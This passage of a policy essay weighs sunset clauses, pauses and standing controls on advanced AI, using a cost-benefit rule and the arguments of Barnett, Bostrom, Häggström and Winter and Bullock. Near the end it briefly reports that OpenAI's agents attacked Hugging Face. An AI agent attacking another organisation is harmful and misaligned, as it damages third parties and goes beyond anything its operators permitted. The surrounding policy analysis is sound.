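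Only Hawley's bill has an end date, and its drafting is incomplete. The sunset clause ends the testing programme, but a separate section that forbids developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in the programme has no expiry date. The fine for breaking that rule is at least $1 million a day. Read literally, the section would forbid all deployment of advanced systems once the programme ended. A court would probably decide that the duty had ended with the programme, but Congress could avoid the question by giving both sections the same end date.

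The bill would also require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan could recommend licensing, a new agency or more money. The department that ran the temporary programme would therefore write the main official argument for its successor. An outside reviewer could write a second report on whether any successor was needed.

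Another bill from Senator Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), takes the opposite approach to a sunset. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A president who wanted to keep the moratorium could veto that legislation.

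### The objection to a fixed end

The main objection to sunset clauses is that they end a control on a date chosen in advance, regardless of the danger at that time. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose avoids this because it would end when a condition is met. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Congress had to renew a control every year and each vote had a 90 percent chance of passing, the control would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five votes. Section 702 and Pennsylvania's opioid emergency ended without a finding that the problem had gone away.

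If developers know when a control will end, they could also buy chips and design experiments in advance, then start all the experiments that day. Suppose that preparing costs a firm $100 million and would be worth $1 billion if the control lapsed. The firm would expect to profit from preparing if it put the chance of a lapse above 10 percent. A control that only postponed research could then end in a sudden burst of research, with more computing power than before.

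Some of this risk comes from poor design. Fewer votes would reduce it, since a control that faced two votes in the same five years would have an 81 percent chance of surviving both. A transition period would give Congress time to correct a mistake, as the clause in Section 702 has given it nine months. A cap on computing power could rise in steps after the expiry date, so that firms had no single day to prepare for. Each of these changes also makes an unneeded control last longer.

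A control that ends only after a finding of safety can continue indefinitely if nobody makes that finding. The agencies that judge whether patent secrecy orders are still needed now end hardly any of them. A test of safety therefore needs an independent judge and a deadline for the judge's decision. Even when a control has no end date, developers can prepare for its end by watching the politics.

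A fixed end is much easier to defend for a secrecy rule or a veto on one model than for a halt on fully automated research. If either of the first two lapses too soon, the harm could be serious, but a government can often impose a new restriction on the next model. A halt that lapses too soon may leave no chance to correct the mistake.

Congress could put the expiry date on licences to run automated research instead of on the halt itself. If it did not vote by that date, every licence would lapse and the halt would apply to all developers, including the incumbents. A missed vote would then release nothing dangerous, and the firms with the most influence in Washington would want a vote. They might use that influence to win back only their own licences, so the vote would also have to cover the rules for new applicants.

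## Whether the risk of permanence is a reason not to act

Expiry dates and outside reviews may shorten a control's life, but a government in a crisis can't count on them. It may have to decide whether to impose a control that it will later be unable to end. The ratchet argument says that it should be reluctant:

1. Emergency controls tend to outlast the danger that justified them.
2. A control that outlasts its danger costs something every year and protects nobody.
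3. A government should therefore demand a very strong case before imposing one.

### Which step the critics reject

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *This time is always different*, holds a strong version of the first premise. He writes that outside forces have sometimes unblocked a big change, but he knows of no committee that had the power to hold a change back until it seemed good and then allowed it. Such bodies have typically "just blocked change indefinitely". The steady loosening of the recombinant DNA rules may not be a counterexample, because Hanson was discussing a worldwide pause on AI, and the National Institutes of Health controlled only research that it paid for.

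Other writers doubt that a pause on AI would last even as long as the danger. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that rivalry is undermining even a conditional slowdown, because Washington would not accept a freeze without confirmation that Beijing was honouring it. This is a good reason to expect an international pause to collapse early, but a weaker reason to expect a purely American control to end, because officials can keep one in force while foreign developers carry on. Rivalry would then make the control more damaging to the United States, but would not necessarily shorten it.

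Some people also dispute the premise that an overlong control protects nobody. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of an online debate about pausing AI, reports the reply that when regulation fails, it predictably blocks good things but usually blocks bad ones as well. His example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says has prevented any major American accident since 1975 but also prevented new plants until 2023. Both claims are overstated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and utilities finished dozens of reactors in the 1980s. Excessive caution about nuclear power may also have killed people. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think that hundreds of thousands have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

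Supporters of a long ban mostly deny that the danger will pass soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on their book's website, says that it cannot. They want the ban to last long enough for biotechnology to make human researchers much more intelligent, which could take decades. The campaign group PauseAI allows for a permanent ban, arguing that if nobody ever learns how to keep such systems under control, nobody should ever train them.

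The inference from the premises to the conclusion can also be challenged, because a control could be worth imposing even if both premises were true of it. The premises establish only that the control would be in force for some years in which it did no good. Whether that drawback is too great depends on what the control would prevent.

### A decision rule

Let d be the amount by which a control lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let A be the cost of the control while the danger lasts, p the probability that the control outlasts the danger, C its cost in each year after that, and T the number of extra years one would then expect it to last. A government should impose the control if

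d × L > A + p × C × T.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and the control costs $20 billion while the danger lasts. Suppose also that the control has a 60 percent chance of outlasting the danger, and that each year it stays in place after that costs $50 billion. These numbers are invented.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (d) | Extra years (T) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Impose it? |
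|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | $100 billion | $80 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | 20 | $100 billion | $620 billion | No |
| 1% | 2 | $1,000 billion | $80 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 20 | $1,000 billion | $620 billion | Yes |

A control that cuts the risk by 0.1 percent stops being worthwhile if its expected lifetime, T, exceeds about 2.7 years. A control that cuts the risk by 1 percent is still worthwhile even if T is 32 years. The ratchet argument is therefore a strong objection only to controls that do little for safety.

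The two values of T are close to the expected durations of domestic U.S. emergencies and of U.S. national emergencies overall. History is therefore some guide to p and T, but only for controls that resemble past ones.

Nobody knows how much a pause would change the risk (d), or even whether it would lower or raise it. A pause might drive research into secret programmes or less careful countries, or end in a burst of research. A pause that raised the risk overall would fail the test even if it ended on time. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but called any such estimate "necessarily very speculative".

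L and C are no easier to estimate. A loss of $100 trillion is less than a year of world output, which is far too low if the catastrophe is human extinction. The cost of an unneeded control may also be far more than $50 billion a year. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year, and that advanced AI might save many of them. If each year of delay caused 1 percent of those deaths, and a government valued each life at $1 million, C would be about $620 billion. Twenty unneeded years at a 60 percent chance would then have an expected cost of about $7.4 trillion, and even the control that cuts the risk by 1 percent would fail.

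A sceptic about controls can't dismiss the danger as speculative while treating the cures that controls would prevent as certain, because both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against people who treat extinction as an infinite loss that outweighs everything else. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could lead to catastrophe, as could leaving it unrestricted.

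### Whether a pause could become indefinite

In a post for the *AI pause debate 2023*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued in detail that a pause might not end. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He used "indefinite pause" to mean legal restrictions with no predictable end date that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

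Barnett saw three ways this could happen. A government could ban the technology outright, as many countries have banned human cloning. It could keep extending a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or a government could set a standard too strict for anyone to meet. Barnett thought extension was the natural outcome for AI because no known method can prove that a new system is safe. Ending the pause would also look more frightening each year, since developers would have a growing amount of unused computing power to apply all at once.

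His argument requires only a test that developers can't pass and officials who are afraid to drop it. It doesn't depend on incumbents or agencies that profit from the pause. He acknowledged that some moratoriums have ended, including the one on recombinant DNA.

Barnett also argued that a long pause would probably require a global police state, because better chips and methods would keep making advanced AI cheaper to build. One reply was that countries would sooner abandon the pause than accept such surveillance. If so, the pause is less likely to become indefinite. The claim that a pause would be hard to sustain and the claim that it would probably last for decades therefore weaken each other. In the decision rule, needing more oppressive enforcement raises C and probably lowers p.

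Another reply was that advocates want a standing rule against unsafe systems, which would allow safe ones. That removes the objection to a blanket ban, but it brings back the problem of proving that a system is safe. If no developer can do so, the rule has the same effect as a ban.

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for arguing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching at once then gives people more expected years than never launching if

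(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

People may do better still by waiting, because safety work can lower the risk. In the main case in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 50 percent, the best wait is 8.4 years when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and 3.6 years when it halves the risk every year. If the initial risk is 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

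Bostrom thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and one of his worries is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Each time the launch date arrives, a government might put it off, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, which would give them good personal reasons to prefer a later date. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but not if a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

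The risk of permanence therefore depends on who is pausing. A leading developer that slows down voluntarily can wait only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement against AI. Bostrom considers a tightly enforced international ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Such a ban would also leak the least, so the controls with the largest d may tend to have the largest T. The table does not show this relationship because it varies d and T separately.

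Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. But this plan needs a government or company that can stop when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest.

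The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that the paper ignores future generations, what most people want and the question of their consent. He thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. In a discussion below the forum version, Bostrom answered that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but one worth analysing separately.

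Counting future generations would change the argument about permanence. If humanity could flourish for millions of years, a control that lasted 20 years too long would do very little harm compared with one that lasted forever, which could forfeit most of that future. A contributor to *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* similarly says that a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, "but only if we eventually lift it". On this view, a government should worry more about the small chance that a control never ends than about how long controls overrun on average.

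### Entrenchment through inaction

A government that does nothing now may not be able to act later, although the ratchet argument assumes that it can. Developers that grow without restriction will have more money for lobbying and more customers who would suffer if their models were switched off. The government could become one of those customers, and an agency that depends on a company's models would find it hard to order that company to stop. Open-weight models also can't be recalled once people have copied them.

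Congress could also lock in the absence of rules. An early version of a budget bill considered in June 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. It would therefore have been unlikely to reverse the provision or to replace the state laws with much federal regulation.

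The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case the control cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent, and a 90 percent chance that the control does nothing, so the average cut is still 0.1 percent. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real. If T is 2, acting now is worth $100 billion minus $80 billion, or $20 billion. Waiting, and then acting only if the danger is real, is worth 10 percent of $920 billion, or $92 billion.

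The $92 billion figure applies only if the government can still act after a year. Let e be the chance that it can't, either because developers have become too powerful or because the catastrophe has already happened. Waiting is worth $92 billion × (1 − e), so acting now is better only if e is above about 78 percent. But the government may not learn within a year whether the danger is real, and if it learned nothing, waiting would only add risk.

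A government can also try to reduce e. If preparation cut e from 50 percent to 10 percent, waiting would be worth about $83 billion instead of $46 billion, so the government could justify spending up to $37 billion on preparation. A society can value the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, even if it hopes not to use that ability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint".

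*Radical Optionality* is a plan for building this kind of ability. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Under their plan, governments would protect whistleblowers, fund public testing of models, set security standards for laboratories, recruit experts (including a reserve for emergencies), and require reports from developers on their most advanced models. Hiring staff and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They worry mainly that an unprepared government might do too little, or panic and do too much.

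They recommend spending "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. The example above doesn't support that, because its limit is $37 billion. But they have in mind a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, which would make L much bigger.

They also consider the objection that a government with a new power will start to see reasons to use it. They reply that the powers to collect information and test models are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies involved. The objection has some historical support, because a mild duty can grow into a licensing requirement, as Minnesota's register of watchmakers did. But incumbents did not fight to keep the 2023 reporting duty, and well-informed officials might notice sooner that a danger had passed.

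The essay appeared in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Amodei called for a slowdown. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation is not enough once serious risks are appearing, and some people think that time has come. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China proved determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. His pause could therefore end without anyone having to prove that AI is safe.

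Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where they argue the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company. They concede that a government might need to take the same kinds of action in a real emergency. Their plan could therefore leave officials well informed about a danger but dependent on a slow Congress or on old powers designed for other purposes.

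Another of their suggestions could partly fill this gap. Congress could pass a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a test showing that a model can do dangerous research without human help. Congress could also set the end date and the terms for new entrants before any developer had a licence to defend. But it would have to describe the trigger before anyone had seen the danger, and Winter and Bullock themselves think governments have been terrible at predicting where technology will go.
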